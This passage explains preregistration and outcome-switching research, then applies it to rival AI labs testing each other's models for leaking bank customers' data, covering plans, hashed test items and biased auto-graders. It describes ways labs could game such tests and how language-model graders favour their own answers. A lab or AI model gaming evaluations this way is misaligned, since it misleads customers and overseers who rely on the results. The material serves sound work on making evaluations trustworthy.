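Registration only exposes a changed outcome if somebody compares the plan with the paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It compared each paper with the protocol, the detailed plan written before the trial, or with the registry entry if no such protocol was public. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, reporting guidelines that allow researchers to change an outcome if they say so, so *COMPare* counted any declared change as correct.

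Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also reported 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, more than five per trial.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* put all of theirs online. *The Lancet* printed 15 or 16 of 20 (the project's own counts differ), after an average delay of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter.

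Some of the editors' replies were hard to reconcile with the results. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said they lacked space for every planned outcome, yet both published papers containing many unplanned ones. *JAMA* also wrote that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who run the registries. The *New England Journal* said that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial. It also denied ever requiring authors to follow CONSORT.

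The editors of *Annals* made a better argument, that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong and pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Researchers may well learn during a trial that they chose a poor measure. But CONSORT already allows for this, and declaring the change lets readers judge the reason. *Annals* also complained that registry entries are often vague or out of date. That was partly true, since only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, and for one trial the team found three conflicting sets of planned outcomes.

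A discrepancy does not prove that a trial's researchers were trying to improve their results, and Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether any change affected a trial's conclusions. An earlier review they cite covers eight studies of this question, which found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials. The journals also differed from one another, which the overall totals do not show. The *New England Journal* rejected all the letters, but its papers correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes, the best record of the five. Its trials were also the most likely to have a public protocol (19 of 22).

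### Undisclosed changes in psychology and related fields

Psychologists had similar trouble keeping to their plans. The journal *Psychological Science* awards a badge to papers with a preregistration. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined all the papers that received the badge between February 2015 and November 2017, which contained 38 plans. It excluded 11 plans, four because it was unclear which document was final and seven because basic details were missing. Six of those seven did not include a statistical analysis.

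Of the 27 studies that Claesen and colleagues could check, two followed their preregistered plans completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 did not fully disclose at least one change, most often in the analysis or in the rules for excluding participants. The checkers asked authors to comment on the findings and gave them the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague.

Many changes to the study plans may have been harmless. One team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake, and disclosed the error. Changes to exclusion rules are more worrying, because a researcher who has seen the answers can often make a result look stronger by dropping participants who don't fit. In a test of language models, Lab A could do the same by discarding unfavorable transcripts as "technical failures".

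Later studies found similar results in other fields. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes a study of research using EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Peter Clayson and colleagues found 385 preregistrations and registered reports. Of these, 92 had led to published papers, and only 15 of those papers fully matched their plans. The sample included registered reports, so advance review does not guarantee that authors keep to the plan or that reviewers notice when they don't. Clayson did not suspect fraud, and thought that busy researchers probably paid little attention to small changes.

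| Who checked | What they looked for | Papers or studies that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Goldacre and colleagues | Planned outcomes in medical trials, with any changes declared | 9 of 67 (13%) |
| Claesen and colleagues | Six parts of a psychology study, with any changes disclosed | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* | The plan followed, or all changes disclosed | 4 (28% of the sample) |
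| Clayson and colleagues | Eight parts of an EEG study, all matching the plan | 15 of 92 (16%) |
| Bennett and colleagues | The same hypothesis in the plan and the sports science paper | 41 of 134 (31%) |

These checks differ in strictness, so the percentages do not show which field's researchers are most careful. But in all five, most papers failed. Bennett and colleagues also found that preregistration was associated with only a modest difference in results. Of the preregistered sports science papers, 61 of 134 (46%) supported their hypothesis, compared with 608 of 1,072 (57%) of those that were not preregistered.

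A failure at *Nature Human Behaviour* was more embarrassing, because the paper was about making research reliable. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported there that new findings in the social and behavioural sciences can replicate at high rates. They stated that they had preregistered their analyses. Bak-Coleman and Devezer disputed the paper, and the journal retracted it in September 2024 after investigating for more than seven months (Jessica, 2024, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*).

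The retraction notice, which *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes, says that the measures and analyses behind the paper's main claim were not preregistered, and that the authors selected outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data". A reader who trusted the word "preregistered" would have been misled until somebody checked it against the registered documents.

### Detail, a checker and a consequence

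A registration can be little more than a notice that a study will take place. An analysis plan specifies which hypotheses the researchers will test and how, including the outcomes, statistical model and data-cleaning rules. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this difference matters, using 15,992 test statistics from 314 papers reporting randomised trials in leading economics journals.

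Researchers who keep adjusting an analysis until its test statistic, z, passes the usual threshold of 1.96 tend to produce too many results just above the threshold and too few just below it. Brodeur and colleagues therefore looked at results with z between 1.46 and 2.46. The share above 1.96 was almost the same with or without preregistration, but among preregistered trials it was about 10 percentage points lower if the preregistration included an analysis plan.

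Preregistered trials with a plan also showed less publication bias. The researchers estimated that a significant result was 2.09 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one when a preregistered trial had no plan, and 1.38 times as likely when it had one. Research teams chose whether to write a plan for their trial, and more careful teams may have done so more often. Still, the comparison suggests why registration had only a weak effect. The paper's 2024 journal version concludes that registrations often lack a plan, or enough detail to limit what researchers do once they have the data.

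If Lab A and Lab B wrote "we will measure how often each model leaks customer data," that would be a registration. An analysis plan would also state whether they count trials or prompts, and how they treat a trial that ends in a software error. One way of counting gives leak rates of 4% against 2%, and the other gives 4% against 20%. If the labs had agreed on what to count beforehand, neither could have chosen between these results after seeing the scores.

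Somebody also has to read the preregistered plan. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years. It also cites a study of PLOS articles suggesting that very few editors and reviewers look at registrations during peer review. The badges at *Psychological Science* had the same weakness, since authors earned them by filling in a form and nobody reviewed their plans.

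Cummins and colleagues have built a tool called RegCheck to speed up checking papers against their plans. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the primary outcome. The software finds the relevant passages in the plan and the paper, and a language model classifies them as consistent, inconsistent or providing too little evidence. The tool displays the passages so that a person can check the classification. In the researchers' made-up example of a drug trial, it flags a limit on kidney function that changed from 30 to 45, which a tired reviewer could easily miss. The researchers are still evaluating the tool's accuracy.

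An arbiter could use such a tool on a reciprocal evaluation, preferably with a model that neither lab built. Checking by hand would also be manageable. If each of twelve tests took as long to check as one of Goldacre's trials, the arbiter would need 12 to 84 hours.

Finally, a rule needs a penalty for those who break it. From January 2018 the journals of the American Economic Association required authors to register field experiments. Yet Brodeur and colleagues found that only 35% of the test statistics from trials in those journals came from trials registered before they ended. The rule required a registration number at submission, so authors could register after the trial was over. Similarly, authors whose trials COMPare checked risked little by switching an outcome, since two of the five journals would not print a letter about it. A registered report carries a stronger penalty, because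 the journal can withdraw its promise to publish if the authors abandon the agreed design.

That penalty would work less well on an AI developer. A psychologist wants to publish, so guaranteed publication removes much of the reward for a positive result. Lab A also wants customers to prefer Model A, and a third party's promise to publish whatever the tests showed would not change that. If the results are bad, Lab A may even be glad to lose the promise. This is another reason for the arbiter to hold the results and have the right to publish them without the lab's consent.

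The consequence must also allow honest changes of plan. Bennett and colleagues planned to analyse four tiers of journals separately, but the lowest had too few papers, so they merged it with the next. They explained the change and published the original analysis in a supplement. The labs could be stricter and always report the planned result first, followed by any replacement, labelled as exploratory. Lab A could still argue for counting prompts, but only after reporting that Model A leaked data in twice as many trials as Model B.

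## Writing a preregistration for tests of a rival's model

Lab A can decide whether to count trials or prompts after seeing its scores, and a test of a language model involves dozens of other such choices. The preregistration therefore needs a lot of detail. Lab A can also already use Model B as any paying customer can, so Lab B needs some assurance that Lab A did not run the test before writing the plan.

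### Cheap reruns and many defensible settings

Vaccaro compares kinds of research by how much it costs to rerun a study and how much the researcher can vary. Psychologists can vary a great deal, but they must recruit and pay more people for each new version of an experiment. Standard machine-learning benchmarks cost little to repeat, but their questions and scoring rules leave researchers less to vary. Behavioural tests of language models are both cheap and flexible, so researchers can more easily keep trying new versions until one gives the result they want.

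Suppose Lab A has drafted four wordings of the bank's instructions and could defend any of three randomness settings and three levels of reasoning. That makes 36 set-ups. At 1,000 short trials each and one cent a trial, running them all costs $360. If Lab A also has two ways of treating refusals and two ways of counting leaks, it has 144 results to choose from, at almost no extra cost because the additional results come from the same transcripts.

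In Vaccaro's anchoring simulation, described earlier, the anchoring index ranged from below zero to above 1 across the 2,430 specifications. On this index, zero means no effect, and human studies typically find 0.3 to 0.6.

A researcher could use these results to fake a robustness check by picking three models from different companies that happened to agree and reporting that the finding held across all three. Similarly, Lab A could write that Model B leaked data "under three different system prompts" without mentioning the nine under which it did not.

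Published scores also vary for ordinary reasons. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered 101,955 published results for 5,816 models into one database. Three organisations had reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The researchers think that differences in set-up probably explain such gaps. If so, a lab could move a rival's score by 14 points using only set-up choices that other evaluators had made in good faith.

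The argument for preregistering inexpensive experiments is that expense no longer discourages researchers from trying every version, so a plan has to. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubted the benefit of preregistration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. But researchers who do meta-analyses of published studies can also redo their work endlessly at almost no cost, and many now register their plans for that reason.

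Publishing the code lets outsiders repeat the run a lab reported, but it doesn't reveal the runs the lab abandoned. Reviewers would also have to search for better or worse settings themselves, and they rarely have the time or budget.

### What the plan has to fix

A plan should name the exact version of each model, since a product name may cover several. A provider can also change how a model behaves without changing its name, so Vaccaro recommends recording the dates of access and archiving every input and output.

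The preregistration should contain the prompts word for word, including the system prompt and any worked examples, because small changes in wording or layout can alter a model's answers. It should also list the sampling settings and any limits on length, time and tool use. A model limited to 500 tokens, for example, may stop before the point in a conversation where it would have leaked a balance.

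Preregistering the number of runs matters because a lab could otherwise stop when it is ahead. Lab A might end the test after 300 runs if Model B is doing badly, and continue to 1,000 if it is not.

If a language model grades the answers, the plan should specify the grader's version, its full instructions, and what happens when it refuses to grade or two graders disagree.

The preregistration should state how Lab A will count refusals. Suppose Model B refuses 500 of 1,000 requests and leaks data in 10 of the others. Its leak rate is 1% of all trials, or 2% of the trials in which it answered. If Lab A repeats each refused request until Model B answers, the rate could be higher. Lab A could defend any of these methods, so it should choose one before it knows which makes Model B look worst.

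The plan should also name the primary outcome and give a decision rule for which values count as a difference. A lab can still test several set-ups, provided it lists all of them beforehand, says how it will combine the results, and reports all of them afterwards. Vaccaro notes that results from three models named in advance and all reported are much better evidence than results from three picked from six.

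The plan can also contain conditional steps. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researchers switch to harder questions from a backup set if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. Lab A could prepare a set of more persuasive callers and commit to using it if neither model leaks anything in the pilot.

Finally, the lab should report in the plan how many versions of the prompt it piloted, on which models, and whether the results influenced its prediction. A lab can legitimately try fifteen versions while developing a prompt, but it may have kept the final one because it produced the expected answer. Readers can allow for that only if they know about the other fourteen.

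### Existing templates

Vaccaro's template covers these fields and is the closest to what Lab A needs. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah offer a shorter one, adapted from the eight-part form of the registration website AsPredicted. It has a useful section on unusable outputs, where researchers define what a valid answer looks like, say how often they will retry an invalid one, and set the share of invalid answers above which they will drop a model.

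*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, covers the whole evaluation project, not just the test, in six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators file a preregistration, publicly or privately, at the end of the third phase and a final report explaining any changes at the end of the sixth. They also state why they want the evaluation, separately from what they will measure. This step could help rival labs, because a test meant to help Lab B repair Model B would need to measure different things from one meant to help customers choose between two products.

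The templates differ on when to run pilots. Vaccaro's researchers disclose their pilots when they file, whereas Carro and colleagues run pilots after filing and let evaluators adjust the protocol in response. They also let evaluators look through the data before the planned analysis and then revise the analysis or the exclusion rules, provided they document why. This flexibility suits a small company testing its own customer-service bot, the kind of user they mainly had in mind. It is too loose for rivals, because Lab A could read Model B's answers and then find plausible reasons to exclude some of them. The labs would do better to finish their pilots before filing, commit to exclusion rules in the plan, and borrow the statement of goals and the final report from PREP-Eval.

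The labs could also check their plan for omissions against the stages in NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2.

Carro and colleagues warn that their protocol can be counterproductive when time is very short or the evaluation is routine. They consider it most valuable when people will use the results as evidence, as in an audit, and suggest that it could supply the requirements for an evaluation contract. A comparison of two rivals' products also produces results that people will use as evidence. To save time, Lab A and Lab B could agree on one form and fill it in for each test.

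### A short plan for Lab A

The following plan covers test 6, on whether a model leaks a bank customer's data. Lab A will run the test on its rival's model and its own, so the same rules apply to both.

| Field | Lab A's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To help banks compare the two models |
| Prediction | Model B will leak data in a larger share of trials than Model A |
| Models | Model A, version of 2 October; Model B, version of 14 October; each through its developer's API with the standard filters on |
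| Prompts | 100 new callers' scripts, in a sealed file; the bank's system prompt, attached word for word |
| Settings | Randomness at 1.0; medium reasoning; at most 4,000 tokens per reply and ten replies per call |
| Runs | Ten per script, so 1,000 per model, all between 11 and 15 January |
| Grader | A named version of a model that neither lab built, with its instructions attached; the arbiter decides unclear cases |
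| Refusals | Count as no leak; Lab A also reports how often each model refuses 50 legitimate requests |
| Errors | Rerun a failed trial once, then exclude it; make no comparison if more than 5% of either model's trials fail |
| Primary outcome | Share of trials in which the model discloses another customer's data |
| Decision rule | Report a difference only if the 95% confidence interval excludes zero, treating each script as one independent unit |
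| Pilot history | Fifteen drafts of the system prompt tried on Model A and four on Model B, with 20 practice scripts that do not count; Model B leaked in 3 of 80 practice trials |

The end of the decision rule may look like a technicality, but it can reverse the conclusion. In the previous section's example, Model A leaked in 40 of 1,000 trials and Model B in 20, a difference of two percentage points. If Lab B treats all the trials as independent, the standard error of that difference is:

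√(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0076, or 0.76 points

The difference is then about 2.6 standard errors, enough for Lab B to announce that Model A is significantly worse. But all 40 of Model A's leaks came from four scripts that failed every time, so the ten repeats of each script added almost no new information. The rule in the plan uses the variation between scripts instead. The variance of the leak rate from script to script is 0.0384 for Model A and 0.0016 for Model B, so the standard error is:

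√(0.0384 / 100 + 0.0016 / 100) = 0.02, or 2 points

The difference is now only one standard error, which could easily be luck. Both calculations appear in published work, and without a plan each lab could choose the one that suited it.

### Testing in secret before filing

Lab A can test Model B before filing its plan because Model B is already on sale, whereas psychologists cannot analyse their participants' answers before recruiting them. Lab A could run all 36 set-ups in October, keep the one in which Model B did worst, and file a plan in November that names only that set-up.

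Vaccaro's template includes a signed statement that data collection has not begun. A lab that had already begun would have to lie both there and in its pilot history. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can do this, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier, especially if the lab must also share its raw outputs.

Carro and colleagues suggest a check that does not depend on the lab's honesty. If reviewers can require changes to a plan, a lab that has already run its test would have to run it again. The arbiter could replace 30 of Lab A's scripts, or move the scene from a bank to an insurer. If Lab A had picked its set-up because of a lucky result, the changed version might no longer favour the lab.

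Lab B could also search its API records for earlier batches of similar scripts. But Lab A could have used another company's account or reached Model B through a cloud provider, and Lab B's customers may not want it searching their traffic to settle a dispute with a competitor.

### Registering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues propose testing a model that did not exist when the researchers registered their plan. The researchers develop their procedure on current models, then register it with a list of the kinds of future model that would qualify. They run the registered procedure on the first qualifying model to come out. They cannot have searched for a set-up that gives the desired answer on that model, and a set-up that gave the desired answer on an older model may not do so on the new one.

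The researchers tested how often such results carry over by using two tasks in which they knew the right answer. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by people or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the correct share of AI reviews was presumably zero. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories, which was the second day in about half the pairs. The researchers ran 11 set-ups on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They counted a result as manipulated if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

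| Task | Manipulated results with a later model to check | Failed to carry over to the next model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |

They then followed their own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven results that had counted as manipulated on the previous model did not carry over to Grok 4.20.

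In the diary task, about 24% of all usable combinations of model and set-up crossed the 53% line. Set-ups that had crossed it on one model crossed it on the next 27% of the time, so searching for a favourable set-up on one model gave a researcher almost no advantage on the next. In the review task, the corresponding figures were about 12% and 26%, so part of the advantage carried over.

Many of the manipulated diary results were probably luck. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time, and Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would have required 59%. Testing the same model on new diaries might have exposed much of that luck. Testing a new model matters more when a set-up exploits a quirk of one version.

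The method held up fairly well in simulations of a researcher trying to game it. When the simulated researcher registered the set-up with the most extreme result, or the one that had worked most often so far, at least 60% of the results still failed to carry over. With models from a single provider, at least 50% failed, though there were few cases. In simulations that added real effects to the diary data, tests on the next model confirmed those effects about as often as a second measurement with the same model did.

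Waiting without registering would not be enough, because four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result in at least one of the 11 set-ups. A researcher free to search could have found such a set-up. A researcher could also register many set-ups privately and reveal only the one that worked. AsPredicted makes this harder by blocking near-identical submissions, and the Open Science Framework, another registry, does so by making registrations public after a set period.

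Lab A and Lab B would face a further problem because the model itself is under test in a reciprocal evaluation. Thomas and colleagues used models as measuring instruments, so they could change models without changing their question. If Lab A finds a real flaw in Model B and preregisters a test of that model's successor, Lab B may fix the flaw before the test. The fix would be good for customers, but Lab A's finding would seem to have failed, even though it was correct about the model people had been using. Lab A should therefore also publish its result for the current model, labelled as exploratory.

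The method also assumes that nobody can use the new model before its release, but a lab can use its own next model for months before then. Lab A could develop a test that its next model passes, register the test a week before the launch, and truthfully say that no qualifying model was on sale when it filed. Tailoring a test to make Lab B's next model fail would be harder, because Lab A doesn't have early access to that model unless the exchange provides it. To prevent such tailoring, each lab would have to declare any unreleased versions it had tried, or an outsider would have to write the scripts.

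Lab B also controls its own release dates. If it knows that the next Model B will be given the bank test, it could first release a minor, very cautious version to be tested instead. Thomas and colleagues advise writing criteria so precise that a third party could decide whether any new model qualifies, and their own criteria excluded small and special-purpose versions. The labs would also need a date after which they test the current model even if no new one has qualified, so that neither can stall.

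Even honest labs would wait longer for a new model than the researchers did, because a reciprocal evaluation depends on one rival's releases. The study's list of qualifying models covered four companies, and the median wait for a new model was about ten days. On that list, Anthropic's releases were 48 days apart on average and OpenAI's were 52.

### Committing to secret test items

Lab A can't publish its 100 scripts in the plan, because Lab B could train Model B on them before the test. But if Lab A keeps them private, it could replace the scripts that Model B handles well and say it had used the new ones all along.

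A cryptographic hash solves this problem. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and even the slightest change to the file gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the word "hello" gives a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. The function is designed so that no one can feasibly work back from the code to the file, or find a second file with the same code.

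Lab A would put the scripts in one file, compute the file's cryptographic hash and write the hash in the plan. Lab B cannot learn anything about the scripts from the hash. After the test, Lab A hands over the file and Lab B computes its hash. If the two hashes match, Lab A has not changed the scripts since it filed the plan.

If the file is short or predictable, Lab B could compute the codes of thousands of likely scripts and look for a match. Lab A can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before computing the code, and revealing the string along with the scripts. If some scripts, such as requests about biological weapons, are too dangerous to share, Lab A can give the file to the arbiter alone.

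The labs can use the same method for the grader's instructions or the analysis code. Reuel and colleagues say that an evaluation report should mention hashes of private preregistrations.

A matching code proves that the file is unchanged, but not that the scripts are fair or that Lab A had never tried them on Model B. Lab A could prepare five files, register their codes in different places and open only the file with the best results. The labs should therefore accept only one code per test, recorded in the plan, and treat a refusal to open the file as a breach of the agreement.

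### Behaviour that nobody predicted

A lab that measured only its registered outcome could miss a worse problem in the same transcripts. Some of the most important findings about language models came from researchers who were looking for something else. In the 2025 exchange, Anthropic used an agent that chose for itself what to investigate.

Vaccaro replies, as do Carro and colleagues, that preregistration allows exploration as long as researchers label it. Suppose Model B leaks almost nothing in the bank test but offers to transfer money to the caller in six calls. Lab A would report the planned result first, then describe the six calls as an exploratory finding. It could then write 100 new scripts about transfers and register a separate test that uses them. If the behaviour appeared again, the finding would be more convincing than if Lab A had pretended to expect it from the start.

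Labeling an analysis exploratory does not make it even-handed. Lab A's staff may read every transcript from Model B in search of surprises and barely look at Model A's. The plan can limit this by requiring staff to read the same number of transcripts from each model, or to spend the same number of hours on each. Lab A should also report how many transcripts it read, since six strange calls mean less in 1,000 transcripts than in 20.

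### How often evaluators preregister

The database that Reuel and colleagues built has a field for a link to a preregistration. It was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

The zero suggests that readers of public benchmark results have no easy way to find a preregistered plan, if one exists. It doesn't show that nobody preregisters evaluations. The researchers fill most of the database from published results and benchmark descriptions, and deliberately leave out commitments made before a run, which they expect other systems to record. An evaluator could also have registered a plan without anyone adding the link. Carro and colleagues mention that the UK's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it used preregistration in its own evaluations.

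Even the basic settings are usually missing. The randomness setting was missing from 93.9% of the results in the database, and the maximum answer length from 95.6%. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. In those cases, the outside evaluators gave 16.6% of this basic information on average, and the developers gave none.

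## Grading answers without favouring either lab

Lab A's plan specifies the auto-grader and its instructions before the test begins. The grader will still make mistakes. If it makes more on Model B's answers than on Model A's, the comparison will be wrong even though both labs followed the plan.

In the bank test, a program that searched each transcript for the other customer's exact balance would miss a model that told the caller the account held "a little under ten thousand". Labs therefore often give the transcript to a language model, along with written instructions that define a failure. This grader may answer yes or no to several criteria, give a score, or pick the better of two answers.

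A grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts can miss a real failure or flag a safe answer. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes. Suppose both models truly fail in 5% of trials and the grader catches every failure, so its sensitivity is 100%. But it wrongly flags 2% of Model A's safe answers and 8% of Model B's, so its specificity is 98% for one and 92% for the other:

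reported rate for Model A = 5% + (2% × 95%) = 6.9%

reported rate for Model B = 5% + (8% × 95%) = 12.6%

Model B appears to fail nearly twice as often. With 1,000 independent trials of each model, the gap would be more than four standard errors, and more trials would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. The grader still marks 95% of the answers correctly overall, a figure that would look reassuring in a report.

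Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found the same problem in real data. An automatic grader agreed with the reference labels on 92% of 288 answers, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six ways of prompting the models. Some of that range may be due to chance, since each rate was based on a few dozen answers at most. In a larger test on matched questions, the difference between two prompts was 9.3 percentage points according to the grader and 2.3 according to the reference labels. Crayton compared prompts rather than labs, and the reference labels came from another language model rather than people, but unequal error rates can distort a comparison between two labs in the same way.

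### Refusals, writing style and policy

A grader can misclassify a polite redirection as harmful help, as OpenAI's did with Claude in 2025. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two graders from different developers. The graders agreed closely on whether models had refused harmless requests, but disagreed about answers that began with a safety warning, included a partial disclaimer or helped only indirectly. If Model B writes many such answers, its failure rate will depend heavily on which grader the labs choose.

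Writing style can change a verdict even when the content stays the same. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in several styles. People gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same labels as the originals. But when the answers read like stories, one safety grader missed 18 of the 50 harmful ones, up from 6 with the original answers. Another missed at most 2 in either version.

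A grader also applies the policy of whoever trained it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of safety graders, found that policies differ across graders and public datasets. A grader trained on Lab A's policy could therefore fail Model B for an answer that Lab B permits, such as a general explanation of how a common fraud works. The labs have to settle such differences in the grading instructions, because checking cannot show which policy is correct.

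A grader's accuracy also depends on the subject matter. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that graders are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit material such as violence. A good record on violent content is therefore weak evidence that a grader will do well on the bank test. A good record on one model also doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on another, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found for several safety graders.

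### Graders that prefer answers like their own

If Lab A uses Model A as the grader, Model A may favour its own answers. This is hard to measure, because a model that ranks its own answers first may simply have written the best ones. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, solved the problem by comparing how different graders ranked the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and then each ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

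self-preference = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the model that wrote it

Self-preference is the number of places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other graders do on average. If the model puts its answer third and the others put it fifth, its self-preference is two places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other graders also ranked Claude Opus 5 first overall, so its self-preference was only 0.97 places even though it ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study does not show whose rankings are medically right.

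*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used tasks that a program could check. When GPT-5 graded computer code against individual tests, it was right 97% of the time. Yet it was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when an unrelated model had written it. Some of that gap may exist because better models make mistakes that are harder to spot, but a large gap remained in three of four bands of difficulty. On a second set of tasks, which asked models to follow simple instructions, GPT-5's self-preference was too small to distinguish from chance.

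The preference extends to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models and never let a model grade its own answers. Each family's answers still received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from graders in the same family than from the others. The graders found text from their own family much more predictable, which was associated with much of the effect. So grading with an older or smaller version of Model A would not be neutral.

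Other studies found less bias, or bias in the opposite direction. *CAREBench* (2026), a set of child-safety tests, found no strong tendency for graders to favour models from their own family. *UDA* (2025) reports that some models rate their own answers higher than other graders do, and some rate them lower. Lab A and Lab B therefore cannot assume how large the bias will be or which lab it will help, and have to measure it on their own test.

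### The same request, a different verdict

A grader can also give different answers to the same request. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to know whether a language model could judge from a partly finished solution whether the final answer would be right. They first had to show that their grader met preregistered thresholds for stability. In one check, they sent it 100 requests, each to rank ten candidates, and repeated them at least 24 hours later. The grader had to return the same ranking in 99 cases, and it did so in 78. An earlier version had failed a similar check. Zhu and Zhang kept to their thresholds, ended the project without testing their original question, and published the failure.

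Their records showed no fault. Every request arrived, every reply had the right format, and the model's name never changed. They first suspected that the provider had altered something overnight, but a follow-up found almost the same agreement within one day (80.5%) as between days (80.0%). Three other providers had similar trouble. The likely cause is that a shared server processes requests in batches, and the batch size slightly changes the arithmetic.

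The test was unusually severe because many of the candidates were nearly tied, so a tiny change could swap two neighbours and count as a failure. The grader's first choice stayed the same in 95 of the 100 cases. Yes-or-no verdicts on leaked bank data should be steadier, except in borderline cases. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot using about 2% of their requests would have shown that the thresholds could not be met. Lab A and Lab B could grade their practice transcripts several times before filing the plan, and report how often the verdict changed for each model.

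### Correcting the reported rates

If the labs know how often the grader is wrong about each model, they can correct the scores. A reported failure is either a real failure that the grader caught or a safe answer that it wrongly flagged:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

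true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, it recovers the right answer for both models:

Model A: (0.069 + 0.98 − 1) / (1 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.049 / 0.98 = 5%

Model B: (0.126 + 0.92 − 1) / (1 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.046 / 0.92 = 5%

The labs can estimate the auto-grader's sensitivity and specificity by having people grade equally large random samples of each model's answers without seeing the auto-grader's verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include the uncertainty from these samples in the final result. Suppose the auto-grader scores 1,000 answers from each model and people grade another 200 from each. The table shows typical estimates and their standard errors, in percentage points, assuming the answers are independent.

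| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-grader alone | 6.9% (0.8) | 12.6% (1.0) |
| Formula | 5% (1.3) | 5% (2.3) |
| People alone | 5% (1.5) | 5% (1.5) |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5% (1.0) | 5% (1.3) |

The formula removes the false gap but increases the uncertainty. The 95% interval for the difference between the models runs from about −5 to +5 points, so the models could still differ substantially. For Model B, using only the 200 human verdicts gives a more precise estimate than the formula does. Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same data. It starts with the failure rate from the human verdicts, then adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the auto-graded failure rates for the full run and for the human-graded sample.

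Failures are rare in this example, which makes sensitivity hard to estimate. A sample of 200 answers would contain only about ten real failures, and a grader that missed a quarter of all failures would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. The table treats sensitivity as if it were known to be 100%, so its standard errors for the formula are too small. Lee and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by adding one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to each count.

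A correction based on a small sample can be too imprecise to be useful. When Crayton estimated error rates from 48 checked answers per prompt, the corrected difference between two prompts was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

Lab A might suggest saving money by estimating the grader's accuracy once and using it for both models. In the example, the average specificity is 95%. Using that for both would give corrected rates of 2% for Model A and 8% for Model B, a slightly larger gap than before the correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case with real biology questions. One model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and a shared correction put it 33 points behind. Prediction-powered inference with separate samples correctly put that model ahead, but by 14.9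 points. The grader was barely better than chance at judging one of the models, and Fiedler advises weakening the claim in such cases instead of looking for a cleverer correction.

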